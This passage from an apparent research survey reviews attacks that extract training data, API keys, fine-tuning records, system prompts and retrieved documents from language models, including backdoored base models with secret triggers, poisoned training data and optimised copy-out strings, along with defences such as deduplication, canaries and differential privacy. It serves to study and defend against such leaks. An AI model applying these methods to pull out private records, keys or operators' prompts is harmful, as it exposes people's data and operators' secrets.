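The starting rates are far above Carlini and colleagues' estimate for a larger model's whole training set, so the passages in this benchmark must be unusually easy to extract. The results show that prompting with a passage's opening alone underestimates memorisation, but they don't measure the risk for a typical document.

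The same technique can also reduce leakage. Ozdayi and colleagues trained a soft prompt, only one token long, that a provider can add to every request to make memorised continuations less likely. The larger model's extraction rate fell from 45.0% to 1.0%, while its perplexity on other text rose by 16.9%, a moderate loss of quality. The defence requires no change to the weights, but the memorised text stays in them. The team tested it only against attackers who prompt with the true opening of a memorised text, not against prompts found by search.

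*LeakAgent* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used reinforcement learning to train an open model to write prompts that extract training data from OLMo. The model tried many prompts of 15 to 64 tokens. Each prompt scored higher the closer OLMo's reply came to a passage in its training data, and training favoured the high-scoring prompts. The first stage looked for passages that seemed likely to leak, and the second concentrated on extracting those in full.

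Across 20,000 queries, 5.9% of the replies matched training data, compared with 0.04% for a repetition prompt and 0.1% for a string of end-of-text tokens. The rate after the first stage alone was 0.2%, so almost all the success came from pursuing passages that the attacker had already located in the training data. The method is therefore more useful to developers, who have the data, than to people trying to steal it. Some training runs failed, and the prompts were often random combinations of tokens, although the team had wanted natural language. The team did not test whether prompts learned on OLMo extract training data from a model whose data is secret.

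### Combining many weak attacks

Most experiments test one prompt on one model, but an attacker can try several of each. More, Ganesh and Farnadi (2025), in *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks*, counted a text as extracted if any combination of prompt and model version produced it. They sampled 100,000 sequences from the training data of the Pythia models and varied the length of the opening used as the prompt, the model size and the training checkpoint.

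Combining attacks extracted texts that the strongest single attack missed. Longer openings work better on average, but some texts appeared only with a short opening, and some only in a smaller model. Adding random characters before the opening lowered the overall extraction rate but exposed a few texts that the clean opening did not. Using several saved versions of one model increased extraction by up to 1.5 times, and varying two factors together increased it by two to three times. For a fixed computing budget, a well-chosen mix of attacks that each needed little computing extracted more than the single attack that needed the most.

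In a test on 2,000 personal details, the best single model produced the correct detail within 100 tokens for 22.2% of prompts. Using five model sizes raised the figure to 31.0%, and using several saved versions raised it to 33.1%. Some of this increase may be luck, because each extra attempt is another chance to guess a common name. A comparison with unseen text, which Cooper and colleagues recommend, would show how much of the increase is luck.

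Removing duplicates from the training data lowered the rates, but combining attacks still raised them. More and colleagues also report a test on "closed-source" models, but they ran it on Llama 2 70B, whose weights are public. The test measured whether the model could recognise a book passage among paraphrases, not whether it would reproduce the passage.

If a company retrains a model on the same records every few months and keeps old versions available, someone who knows the start of a document has several chances to extract the rest. Testing only the newest version will therefore underestimate the risk.

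### Attacks through the chat box

The simplest prompts that need neither weights nor training data are strings of punctuation. *Special Characters Attack* (2024) uses symbols such as the braces in data files and the @ and # signs in emails and posts, alone or mixed with letters. The idea is that these symbols appear next to particular texts so often in the training data that they trigger the model to reproduce those texts. The paper reports leaks of code, web pages and personal information, and says the symbols trigger leaks more effectively than repeated words. The attack relies on a guess about what training data looks like, whereas Ko and colleagues searched for prompts that confused the model.

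Automated attacks on commercial models have since become more targeted. Codebreaker, a 2025 method, repeatedly alters prompts to extract personal information from code-writing models, including commercial ones. It guides these changes using semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning. An attacker can estimate this by comparing several answers, without seeing token probabilities.

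Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs*, went after API keys, the long random strings that programs use as passwords for online services. Developers sometimes leave them in public code by mistake. The attack works in four steps:

1. It takes the standard code for calling a service and makes small changes that don't affect how the code works, such as renaming variables or adding comments.
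2. It asks the target model to complete each version, and keeps only keys with the right prefix, characters and length.
3. It fine-tunes a local open model on those answers, to create a rough copy of what the target knows about keys.
4. It samples many more keys from the copy and discards those with repetitive stretches, which are common in invented keys and rare in real ones.

The third step gives the attacker a local copy that they can query without limit and whose probabilities they can see. In a controlled test, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned three open models on code containing real keys, 100 from each of five services. The attack recovered an average of 35 to 49 keys per hundred, depending on the model, compared with 28 to 44 from asking the target directly. The local copy added only five to seven keys per hundred. Many of the candidate keys were also false, and for OpenAI only about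 one in 42 was real.

They then tested three deployed models. Qwen3-27B returned three keys, Claude Haiku 4.5 two and GPT-Codex 5.3 one. The team found all of these keys on GitHub, the largest public code site. A model is very unlikely to guess such a string, so this is good evidence that the models had memorised the keys. The team did not check whether the keys still worked, and the GitHub search could confirm only keys that were already public.

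The prompts needed no adversarial suffix. They were ordinary code, and they worked because they resembled the text around the secret. A company that finds one of its keys in public code should therefore revoke the key as well as delete the file.

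## Recovering company records from fine-tuned models

The novels, web pages and API keys in the extraction experiments came mostly from the models' pretraining data. A company's own records usually enter a model through fine-tuning, where each record has far more influence. Savine (2024), in *AI Safety*, a thesis on memorisation in medical text, fine-tuned Llama 2 on about 2,900 short reports of drug side effects, with three passes over the data. The reports totalled roughly 110,000 tokens, compared with two trillion in the model's pretraining data.

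Each extra training pass has much the same effect as an extra copy of the record. The format of business records adds to the risk. In a set of customer files, the wording around a phone number hardly varies, so the model soon learns to predict it well, and most of what remains to learn is the numbers themselves. An attacker who can guess the wording can also use it as a prompt.

In *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025) measured how often fine-tuned models reproduced phone numbers from Enron emails. They fine-tuned two small open models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B, on 14,500 ordinary emails and 2,000 that contained a phone number. They then gave each model the text before a number and took its most probable continuation. When the training set held only one copy of the email, Llama completed 33.5% of the numbers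 correctly and Qwen 44.8%. The attacker must already have the email's text up to the number. Public pretraining datasets include Enron emails, so the models may have learned some of the numbers before fine-tuning.

### Settings that raise memorisation

Both experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap and common way to fine-tune. It leaves each original weight matrix *W* fixed and learns a small correction:

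*W* + *BA*

If *W* has *d* rows and *k* columns, *B* is *d* by *r* and *A* is *r* by *k*, where the rank *r* is a small number. An attention matrix in the smallest Llama 2 model has 4,096 rows and columns, or about 16.8 million weights. At rank 1, the correction consists of only 8,192 numbers. The Enron results show that even a correction this small can memorise records.

Savine compared corrections to different matrices by testing how well an attacker could recognise the training reports. The test uses the ratio

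*LR*(*x*) = (probability of *x* under the base model) ÷ (probability of *x* under the fine-tuned model)

A low ratio means fine-tuning made the text much more probable, which suggests it was in the training set. The table gives the AUC, the chance that a random training report looks more like training data than a random unseen one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1.

| Matrix adapted | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 4 |
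|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Key | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Value | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Output | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

The query and key matrices determine how strongly a token attends to each earlier token. The value and output matrices determine what information it takes from those tokens, which may be why these matrices memorise more. Memorisation also increased with rank, up to a rank of about 50.

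Companies that avoid adapting the riskier matrices may lose performance, because adapting them also tended to improve performance most in earlier tests on GPT-3. Savine also couldn't tell in advance which reports were at risk. How predictable a report was to the base model didn't correlate with how much of it the fine-tuned model memorised, although more varied data might have given a different result.

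These scores measure recognition, which is easier than extraction. In one example, the model's fine-tuning data included 16 copies of a report. Given the first half, the model reproduced the whole second half when sampling stayed close to the most probable tokens. With more random sampling, the longest match was six tokens.

### What leaks from a task bot

A task bot is a chatbot that helps customers do something specific, such as book a table. At each turn, it writes a structured summary of the customer's requests, called the dialogue state, which might list a restaurant, Italian food, seven o'clock and three people. The software uses this state to search a database, and the bot then writes its reply.

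Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots*, tried to recover these states. They used LoRA to fine-tune the seven-billion-weight Llama 2 on MultiWOZ, a public set of 8,438 dialogues about hotels, trains, restaurants and similar services. They did not try to extract the customers' own messages, but the states repeat the customers' details. They argue that the bot would not have memorised the messages because it was trained only to predict states and replies from them.

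Their attacker can't see the model's weights but can see token probabilities, and can make the model start writing a state with no conversation before it. An ordinary customer using a chat window usually can't do either, but the team suggests that an insider, a service provider or someone who finds an exposed interface might have this access.

In the untargeted attack, the bot generated 10,000 samples without being given information about any customer. After removing duplicates, the team found 336 states that matched the training data, or 14.4% of the distinct states. These were mostly short, averaging fewer than two details each. The team then ranked the candidates and kept the top 100.

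An ordinary perplexity ranking favours stock phrases, which are probable everywhere. The team therefore divided how surprising a continuation is after the start of the state by how surprising it is alone:

score = Σ log *p*(*xᵢ* | start, earlier tokens) ÷ Σ log *p*(*xᵢ* | earlier tokens)

Suppose two continuations each have a probability of 1 in 100 after the start. Without the start, the first has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the second, a stock phrase, has a probability of 1 in 150. The first scores 0.50 and the second scores 0.92. The lower score indicates that the model associates the first continuation with this particular start.

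| Candidates from ordinary sampling | States found in training data | Individual values found in training data |
|---|---|---|
| All, unranked | 14.4% | 15.0% |
| Top 100 by perplexity | 26.0% | 60.5% |
| Top 100 by the new score | 42.0% | 70.3% |

In the targeted attack, the team supplied part of a real state and asked for the rest. This recovered thousands of states. In the best case, all of the values in the top 100 states matched the training data, as did over 70% of the states themselves.

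These percentages overstate the danger to any one customer. The experiment is better evidence that states can leak than of how often private ones do. The scoring counted a value as correct if it appeared anywhere in the training set, and a state as correct if it was part of any training state. An output such as "a train on Friday for two people" would count as correct even if the bot had only learned what bookings usually look like. The team did not report how often the same candidates matched dialogues the bot had never seen. MultiWOZ is also role-played, so no real customer's plans leaked.

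Giving the attacker more of a state initially lowered precision, although longer prompts usually help extraction. This happened because longer states were rarer in the training data. In a ten-turn dialogue, a customer's first request is repeated in the state at each of the next nine turns, while a detail from the last turn appears only once. Precision recovered only when the attacker supplied more than about six details.

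Zhang, Zhao and colleagues propose training on whole dialogues, with each turn recording only what is new. They also suggest randomly changing names and numbers in both the conversation and the state during training, so that the bot learns to copy values from the conversation instead of recalling them. They did not test either defence.

### Telling a real record from an invented one

Membership inference means testing whether a text was in a model's training data. An attacker without the originals needs such a test to separate real records from plausible inventions. Al Sahili and colleagues compared 11 of these tests on a benchmark of 1,000 fairly easy passages that GPT-Neo had seen in pretraining. The model wrote 20 continuations of each passage's opening, and each test picked the one most likely to be genuine. Taking the most probable continuation was right for 50.8% of the passages, and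 the best test was right for 51.0%.

The tests helped somewhat more when the attacker could discard doubtful picks. At a threshold that let through 5% of the wrong picks, filtering by plain probability kept 37% of the right ones, while filtering by a ratio that is essentially the inverse of the task-bot score kept 41%.

The share of accepted records that are real depends on how many of the attacker's guesses were right to begin with. If 508 of 1,000 guesses are right, the plain-probability threshold accepts about 189 right ones and 25 wrong ones, so 88% of the accepted records are real. If only 10 of the 1,000 are right, which is more realistic for a rare private record, the same threshold accepts about four right ones and 50 wrong ones.

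Correct answers are easier to tell from wrong ones when the model is fine-tuned. For the Enron phone numbers, raw probability separated the two with an AUC of about 0.91 on both models. A classifier that used only the text scored 0.64. Al Sahili and colleagues conclude that the model's confidence is a reliable sign of memorised content in targeted extraction. A service that hides token probabilities removes that sign, but an attacker can still repeat a request and note which answers recur.

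### Base models altered by their publisher

Most companies that fine-tune start from a model that someone else published. Zhang, Sun and colleagues showed in *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) that a dishonest publisher could prepare such a model to reveal the data a later user trains it on. Before release, the publisher trains the model to respond to a secret instruction by repeating questions from its training data. A company then fine-tunes the model on its own questions and answers and puts it online. When the publisher sends the secret instruction, the model repeats the company's questions.

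The team tested four open models with 3 to 32 billion weights, fine-tuning them on sets of 5,000 examples. In realistic conditions, the attack recovered up to 76.3% of the questions word for word. When the attacker also knew how the questions began, the figure rose to 94.9%. The altered models did as well as the originals on general benchmarks, so ordinary performance tests would not have revealed the changes.

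The attack works because many companies train the model to predict users' questions as well as the answers, which was the default in several fine-tuning tools. Training on the answers alone should remove much of the risk of exposing the questions, because the model would no longer be trained to predict them. The model could still memorise the answers.

Inspecting the model for the hidden behaviour is unreliable. If the secret instruction was in plain English, a similarly worded request also drew out an unusual amount of training data, which might alert the company. When the team used a nonsense phrase, the altered model responded to the plain-English request much as an unaltered one would, but the secret phrase still recovered 35.9% of the questions. More fine-tuning on the company's data made the attack more effective because it strengthened memorisation.

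*Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) describes an attack hidden in the code that accompanies a downloaded model. When a company uses this code to fine-tune the model, the code makes the model memorise secrets such as API keys, which the attacker later retrieves by sending prompts. The attacker can also check that a retrieved secret is genuine. Keeping the data on the company's own machines does not prevent the attack, because the secrets leak through the finished model. Refusing to run code supplied with the weights would block this attack, but not attacks that alter the weights themselves.

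### Planted training data

An attacker who did not publish the model may still be able to add to its training data, for example by submitting forms that a company later trains on. In *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026), Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues asked whether such an attacker could make the model leak someone else's record without having seen that record.

The planted records resemble the target record but contain different values for the secret. Training on them makes the model assign low probability to values close to the real one. When the model later trains on the real record, it can fit the true value only as an isolated exception, so it memorises that value. The attacker must know the form of the record and the wording that precedes the secret, and must plant many records for each target record.

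The experiments used 100 invented secrets, such as social security and credit card numbers. The table shows how many of these secrets a model would produce with a probability above 0.5, given as a range across nine language models with 82 million to 13 billion weights. At that probability, an attacker has at least a 75% chance of seeing the secret within two attempts.

| What the attacker controls | Secrets with a probability above 0.5 |
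|---|---|
| Nothing (no attack) | 0–1% |
| Some training data | 54–100% |
| Some training data and the training procedure | 99–100% |

The models' scores on general benchmarks barely changed. All three Llama models leaked at least 98% of the secrets even when the attacker controlled only data. But each model trained on its data 20 times, compared with three in Savine's experiments, which probably helped the attack.

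The team also tested federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. Each trains its own copy and sends only the changes. In tests on the same nine models, with one dishonest participant among ten, the shared model gave 83% to 100% of the other participants' secrets a probability above 0.5. Of four defences that examine or limit participants' changes, two failed, a third removed the attacker but also some honest participants, and the fourth, AlignIns, removed only the attacker.

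### Removing duplicates and planting canaries

Deduplication is the cheapest defence during training. In the Enron experiment, Al Sahili and colleagues varied how many times each email with a phone number appeared:

| Model | 1 copy | 2 copies | 3 copies | 4 copies | 5 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.5% | 37.6% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 44.8% | 60.8% | 87.6% | 90.0% | 94.4% |

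Cutting five copies to one would more than halve the leak, but the model would still output at least a third of the numbers. Looking for duplicates by comparing whole files also misses much of the repetition in business data. A signature with the same phone number can appear in hundreds of otherwise different emails, and a task bot's training data repeats the same booking at every turn of a conversation.

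To find out how much leaks despite such measures, a company can plant canaries, which are invented secrets that it adds to the training data and later tries to recover. A random number works well, because the model could know it only from training. The usual measure is exposure. If *R* is the set of all possible values, and the tester ranks them by the probability the model gives each one, then

exposure = log₂|*R*| − log₂(rank of the canary)

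A nine-digit number has a billion possible values, so the canary's maximum exposure is about 29.9, which it reaches when it ranks first. At rank 1,000, its exposure is 19.9, so an attacker could find it within a thousand guesses. A number that was not in the training data would typically rank around half a billion, for an exposure of about 1.

Canaries measure how well the model memorises records like them. They need to resemble the real records in format and number of copies, or the result will be misleading. They also reveal little about an altered base model unless the tester knows its secret instruction.

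### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect the trained model. Let *M* be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let *D*₁ and *D*₂ be two datasets that differ in one record. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results,

Pr[*M*(*D*₁) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*₂) ∈ *S*] + δ

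A smaller ε gives stronger protection. The term δ allows for a small probability that the guarantee fails, and should be far below one divided by the number of records.

Suppose an attacker wants a customer's random six-digit code. If the model never saw the customer's record, a single guess has a one-in-a-million chance. If the model trained on the record with ε = 2, the chance is at most e² (about 7.4) times as high, or roughly seven in a million, plus δ. With ε = 8, the limit is about 3,000 times as high, or 0.3%. With ε = 16, the limit reaches 100%, so the formula guarantees nothing for a code this short.

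The standard method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which changes each training step as follows:

1. It computes a separate gradient for each training example.
2. It shrinks any gradient *g* longer than a limit *C*, multiplying it by *C*/‖*g*‖. With a limit of 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to a fifth.
3. It adds the gradients together, plus random noise in proportion to *C*.
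4. It updates the weights with the noisy average.

The limit stops an unusual record from having an outsized effect, and the noise hides the effect it still has.

The protection from differential privacy depends on what counts as one record, as well as on ε. A guarantee for each email protects a customer who appears in fifty emails less than it protects a single email. Under the standard rule for groups, a guarantee of ε for one record weakens to *k*ε for *k* records, so an ε of 2 per email becomes 100 for that customer.

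### The cost of private training

In the altered-base-model experiments, private fine-tuning stopped the attack almost completely, cutting the average share of a question that the model reproduced from 50.9% to about 1%. This held even at ε = 100, where the formal guarantee is worthless, so adding noise during training can protect data much better in practice than the guarantee implies. But accuracy on a set of maths problems fell from an already low 14.0% to between 1.2% and 4.6%. Zhang, Sun and colleagues also found that training took about one and a half times as much memory and time.

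The fine-tuning results in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) show that the loss depends on the task and the model. One task was to sort news stories by topic. The other was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing is right about a third of the time.

| Model and task | No privacy | ε = 3 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
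| Llama 3.2 1B, news topics | 90.1% | 75.3% | 77.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, sentence pairs | 79.5% | 46.2% | 48.3% |
| VaultGemma 1B, news topics | 90.7% | 82.5% | 83.9% |
| VaultGemma 1B, sentence pairs | 59.9% | 36.3% | 37.7% |

A company might accept the drop in performance on news topics, but on sentence pairs, private training left VaultGemma barely better than guessing. Weakening the privacy guarantee from ε = 3 to ε = 8 recovered only 1.4 to 2.1 percentage points, so a company gains little on these tasks by relaxing privacy within that range.

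Google trained VaultGemma with differential privacy from the start of pretraining. The paper *VaultGemma* (2025) describes the model as the largest open-weight model trained this way, though it has only one billion weights. The guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Its developers ran the usual 50-token test on about a million training samples and detected no exact or approximate memorisation, whereas every earlier Gemma model had shown some.

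Repeated sequences count as separate records under the guarantee, and the training mix could include a document up to seven times. By the group rule, the guarantee for such a document could weaken to ε = 14. The model also performs well below its contemporaries. It correctly answered 51.8% of a set of easy science questions, compared with 71.3% for Gemma 3 1B and 51.1% for the 1.5-billion-weight version of GPT-2. The developers estimate the gap at roughly five years of progress.

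VaultGemma's private pretraining protects the people whose text Google collected, but not the records of a company that later fine-tunes the model without differential privacy. Likewise, private fine-tuning doesn't protect text that a model memorised in pretraining. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) considers whether privately trained models state more falsehoods, a possible drawback that accuracy scores may miss.

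### A claimed way past differential privacy

Al Mamun and colleagues confirmed that DP-SGD stops a poisoned model from writing out the secret. They then proposed a second attack, which they say gets past this defence. The attacker lists candidate values and obtains the model's loss on each one and on its close neighbours. The planted records should make the loss on the true value much lower than the loss on the values around it, so the attacker ranks the candidates by this gap. The attack requires a service that reveals the loss for any text the attacker submits.

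They tested it on one nine-digit number in GPT-2 Small, a model with 124 million weights:

| ε | Model's loss on unseen text | Position of the true number |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.81 | Top 100 |
| 100 | 4.01 | Top 100 |
| 500 | 3.76 | Top 50 |
| Infinite, least noise | 0.71 | First |

The attack ranked the true number first only where ε was infinite, meaning the training had so little noise that it offered no guarantee. At ε = 10, the true number's gap was smaller than the false candidates' average gap. The true number could still rank in the top 100 only if the candidate list was short. If the list had covered all billion possible numbers, the guarantee would have limited the true number's chance of ranking in the top 100 to about 0.2%.

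No attack can break the privacy guarantee, because its definition covers every dataset, including a poisoned one, and anything an attacker might do with the finished model. The experiment therefore shows that it is unsafe to add a little noise and call the result private. Al Mamun and colleagues show more convincingly that a meaningful guarantee can make a model much worse. Their model with such a guarantee was of little use, with a loss of 4.81, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 123, compared with about 2 at the least noise. However, GPT-2 Small is tiny, and larger models might lose less performance.

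A company that buys private training also has to trust the supplier. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) proves that, if secure digital signatures exist, any private training method has a dishonest version that breaks the privacy guarantee, and no one can detect this by only sending queries. To verify the supplier's claim, the company would need evidence from the training process.

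## Queries that make a retrieval system copy out its documents

A company can avoid most of the risks of fine-tuning by supplying its records through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which doesn't change the model's weights. But a user who can't open the document store may still be able to make the model copy out the passages that the software places in its context window.

### The path of a query

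Before anyone asks a question, the software splits the company's documents into passages and runs each one through an embedding model. This model turns a text into a list of several hundred numbers, called its embedding, and gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings. When a question arrives, the software embeds it too and compares it with the stored passages, often by cosine similarity:

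similarity = (*q* · *d*) ÷ (‖*q*‖ × ‖*d*‖)

Here *q* is the embedding of the question and *d* that of a passage. A score near 1 means the two are about the same thing, and a score near 0 means they are unrelated. The software adds the *k* passages with the highest scores to the operator's instructions and the question. It sends all of this to the model, and the user sees only the answer.

Suppose a new employee asks how much leave she gets. The passage on leave scores 0.81, one on sick pay 0.58 and one on salary bands 0.44. If *k* is 3, the salary bands go into the context window, although a normal answer would not mention them.

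An attacker has to get the wanted passages retrieved and then make the model copy them. In *The Good and The Bad*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built each query from text on the subject they wanted and a command to repeat the context. The software embeds the whole query, so a long command gives queries on different subjects similar embeddings, and they retrieve fewer distinct passages. With a one-word command, the queries retrieved more distinct passages, but the model often failed to copy them.

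### Asking for the documents outright

Hand-written commands worked well on the models of 2024. Zeng and colleagues sent 250 queries, each made of random web text and a short command, to a system that held Enron emails. The system's model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, copied at least 20 consecutive tokens from the emails in 116 of its answers. When the queries instead contained wording that usually precedes contact details, 250 queries extracted 205 pieces of personal information. Queries about named diseases extracted 148 records from a store of medical dialogues.

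Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans*, tested ten open models on Wikipedia articles too new to have been in their training data. They scored each answer from 0 to 100 by its overlap with the retrieved text. Nine models scored above 70, and the 72-billion-weight version of Qwen1.5 scored 99. The base versions of four models scored about 66 points lower on average. Alignment therefore makes a model more likely to follow a request to copy retrieved text, even though it made ChatGPT less likely to recite its training data.

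The team also attacked 25 GPTs, custom versions of ChatGPT that their makers can supply with files. A direct request failed, so the team got the GPTs to reveal their instructions, which named an internal search tool. The team then asked for that tool's raw results. In March 2024, all 25 leaked text from their files within two queries, at about 750 words per query.

With 100 queries, the team recovered 42% of a 77,000-word novel from one GPT and 3% of a 1.6-million-word Wikipedia collection from another. The Wikipedia extraction produced more text, roughly 50,000 words compared with 32,000, and its percentage is low mostly because the collection is so large.

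Retrieval makes a model reveal less of its training data. Zeng and colleagues gave GPT-Neo the openings of 1,000 Enron emails from its training data, and it approximately reconstructed the rest of 213. When the context also contained passages retrieved from other collections, it reconstructed between 33 and 70. Random filler had almost no effect, so the model seems to have relied on the retrieved text instead of its memory. When that text consisted of other people's emails, the model output their phone numbers instead.

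### Stealing the system prompt

The context window also holds the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model. It is there for every question, so an attacker doesn't have to retrieve it. Many developers consider it a trade secret. For *PLeak*, Hui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) examined 7,165 applications on Poe, a platform that hosts chatbots, and found that developers had hidden the prompts of 55% of them.

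PLeak uses a gradient search similar to GCG to find strings that make a model output its system prompt. Because the attacker has not seen the real prompt, the search uses a set of sample prompts as targets. A whole prompt is a difficult target, so the search begins with the first 30 or 50 tokens of each sample and extends the target in steps. The resulting strings are only 8 to 16 tokens long.

The team used Llama 2 to find four strings, then sent them to 50 Poe applications whose prompts were public, so they could check the answers. They didn't know which models the applications used. A single string recovered 42% of the prompts exactly. Using all four strings and keeping the longest text that any two answers shared raised the figure to 68%. The best hand-written queries recovered 20%, and a version of GCG adapted to the task recovered 8%.

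PLeak can also make the model alter its output in a way the attacker can undo, such as by adding a prefix to each sentence. When a filter deleted any sentence identical to one in the system prompt, PLeak still recovered 30% of the prompts, while every other method recovered none.

Attackers can use a stolen system prompt in further attacks. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) cites a flaw in Windsurf, a coding assistant, that let attackers use the leaked instructions to abuse a poorly protected web tool and take configuration files. Developers should keep passwords out of the system prompt and assume that users can read it.

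### MARAGE

Retrieved passages are harder to extract than system prompts because they are often longer and change with every question. In *MARAGE*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) searched for one string that would make a model copy whatever passage came before it. The attacker adds the string to an ordinary question. The question causes the system to retrieve passages, so the string only has to make the model copy them.

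The search minimises this loss over a set of sample passages:

*L* = −Σ αⁱ log *p*(*dᵢ* | prompt, *d*₁ … *dᵢ*₋₁), summed over every passage *d* and every token position *i*

The prompt contains the operator's instructions, the passage, the question and the string. Without the factor αⁱ, this would be GCG's loss with the passage as the target. But the passages in the hardest MARAGE test averaged 830 tokens, far more than GCG's usual targets. A search that gives every token equal weight has trouble finding a string that works on new passages.

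Hu and colleagues therefore gave the early tokens more weight. With α = 0.9, the tenth token has a weight of 0.35 and the fiftieth 0.005, so the first 22 tokens account for about nine-tenths of the total weight. This works because a model that has started to copy a passage usually continues. On Llama 3 8B, strings found with this weighting extracted 79.6% of new passages in full, compared with 29.3% for strings found without it.

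MARAGE also avoids GCG's hundreds of trial runs per step, which take a lot of computation when the target is long. It keeps a row of adjustable vectors, like a soft prompt. At each step it replaces every vector with the nearest real token, computes the gradient for those tokens and uses it to adjust the vectors. Unlike a soft prompt, the result is text that anyone can type. The search can also add up gradients from several models if their token vectors have the same length.

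For the main test, the team used 50 web passages to find a 20-token string for each of five open models, then tried each string on other passages from the same collection. An attempt succeeded only if the output contained the entire passage, apart from line breaks and special characters. The hand-written command came from Zeng and colleagues.

| Method | Llama 3 8B | GPT-J 6B | Vicuna 7B | OPT 6.7B | Mistral 7B |
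|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written command | 8.2% | 19.6% | 7.8% | 59.6% | 11.0% |
| GCG | 4.8% | 39.0% | 25.0% | 45.2% | 7.8% |
| PLeak | 0.6% | 20.2% | 6.8% | 76.8% | 5.0% |
| MARAGE | 79.6% | 77.2% | 72.8% | 88.6% | 46.8% |

PLeak often copied the beginning of a passage and then produced jumbled text. It did much better on biology texts averaging 160 tokens, extracting 65.0% of them from Llama 3, while MARAGE extracted 88.3%. The comparison with GCG is less fair, because the team cut the number of swaps GCG tested per step from 512 to 16 to save computation.

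The strings also transferred between open models. One found on Llama 3 alone extracted 40.5% to 87.5% of the biology texts from two sizes of Vicuna, Mistral and Qwen2.5. Searching on Llama 3, GPT-J and OPT together raised the range to 62.5% to 100%. Part of that gain comes from extra attempts, since the joint search produces three strings and a text counted as extracted if any of them worked.

These rates are a poor guide to commercial systems for several reasons. The largest model had 33 billion weights, and the team tested no commercial one. They also skipped the search step and gave each model a question paired with its passage. In a real system, adding 20 tokens of gibberish to the query would change its embedding and might retrieve the wrong passage. The 88.3% figure for Llama 3 also depended on beam search, which compares several continuations before choosing one. With ordinary sampling,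 which many chat products use, the rate fell to 69.3%.

Optimisation helps most when a model resists copying its context or loses its place while doing so. Instructing Llama 3 not to repeat its context cut the success rate of the hand-written command from 8.2% to about 1%, but MARAGE's only from 79.6% to 78.8%. If a model readily follows instructions, the attacker may not need to search for an optimised query. Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, found that GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini copied more of their context in response to plain commands than two small open models did.

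### Emptying a store over many queries

Each answer can reveal only the few passages the search found, so an attacker who wants to copy the whole document store needs queries that keep reaching new parts of it. Earlier methods, such as RAGThief and PirateRAG, have a language model write the next query from the passages already stolen. *SNAPRAG* (Coşğun, Küpçü and colleagues, 2026) replaces that model with a token search.

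SNAPRAG takes a stolen passage and swaps some of its tokens to make its embedding less similar to those the attacker has already seen. For a candidate query *T* and a set *E* of those embeddings, it maximises

novelty = −(1/|*E*|) Σ cos(*T*, *e*), summed over every *e* in *E*

where cos is the cosine similarity between the embedding of *T* and *e*. The attacker computes this with a freely available embedding model, which need not be the one that the company uses. The search produces up to six variants of each passage and sends the most unusual first, each with a hand-written command to copy the context. MARAGE optimises the copying and leaves the retrieving to an ordinary question, and SNAPRAG does the reverse.

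The team attacked five systems, each storing 1,000 passages. They counted a passage as recovered if the stolen text overlapped substantially with it, a looser standard than MARAGE's.

| Store | Model | Queries sent | Share recovered | Queries to recover half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology questions | Llama 3.2 3B | 2,000 | 69.7% | 997 |
| Wikipedia | Phi-3.5-mini | 2,000 | 68.5% | 942 |
| Web text | Llama 3.2 3B | 2,000 | 79.3% | 453 |
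| Covid-19 research | Llama 3.1 8B | 1,000 | 92.1% | 219 |
| Scientific papers | Llama 3.1 8B | 1,000 | 96.9% | 208 |

On the last two stores, nearly every query yielded a new passage. But the models are small, and the stores are tiny by company standards. If the number of queries grew in proportion to the store, extracting half of 100,000 passages would take about 20,000 to 100,000 queries.

SNAPRAG's queries are easy to recognise because they contain an explicit command to copy. IKEA, a 2025 attack, uses ordinary questions instead. It picks topics related to the information it has already extracted, then moves on to new ones. RAGCrawler builds a map of the facts it has collected and generates questions to fill the gaps. Neither is designed to obtain the original wording, and the answers are mostly paraphrases. That would hardly matter to a competitor who wants a price list, though it would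 to someone stealing a novel.

Qi, Sahu and colleagues compared IKEA with five other attacks on stores of emails, medical dialogues, fiction and encyclopedia entries. The models that wrote the answers all date from 2024, so the results do not show how readily the leading models of late 2026 copy their context. Improvements in the model should affect IKEA less, because answering its questions is what the model is meant to do.

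### Defences that inspect the text

Instructions not to reveal the context are the easiest defence to add, but their effect varies widely. When Qi, Zhang and colleagues told Llama 3 8B not to repeat anything from its context, the share of the text they could reconstruct fell only from 88.9% to 87.6%. Qi, Sahu and colleagues found that a similar instruction reduced leakage for most attacks, but much less for IKEA. Such an instruction is in the same context window as the attacker's text, which can counteract it.

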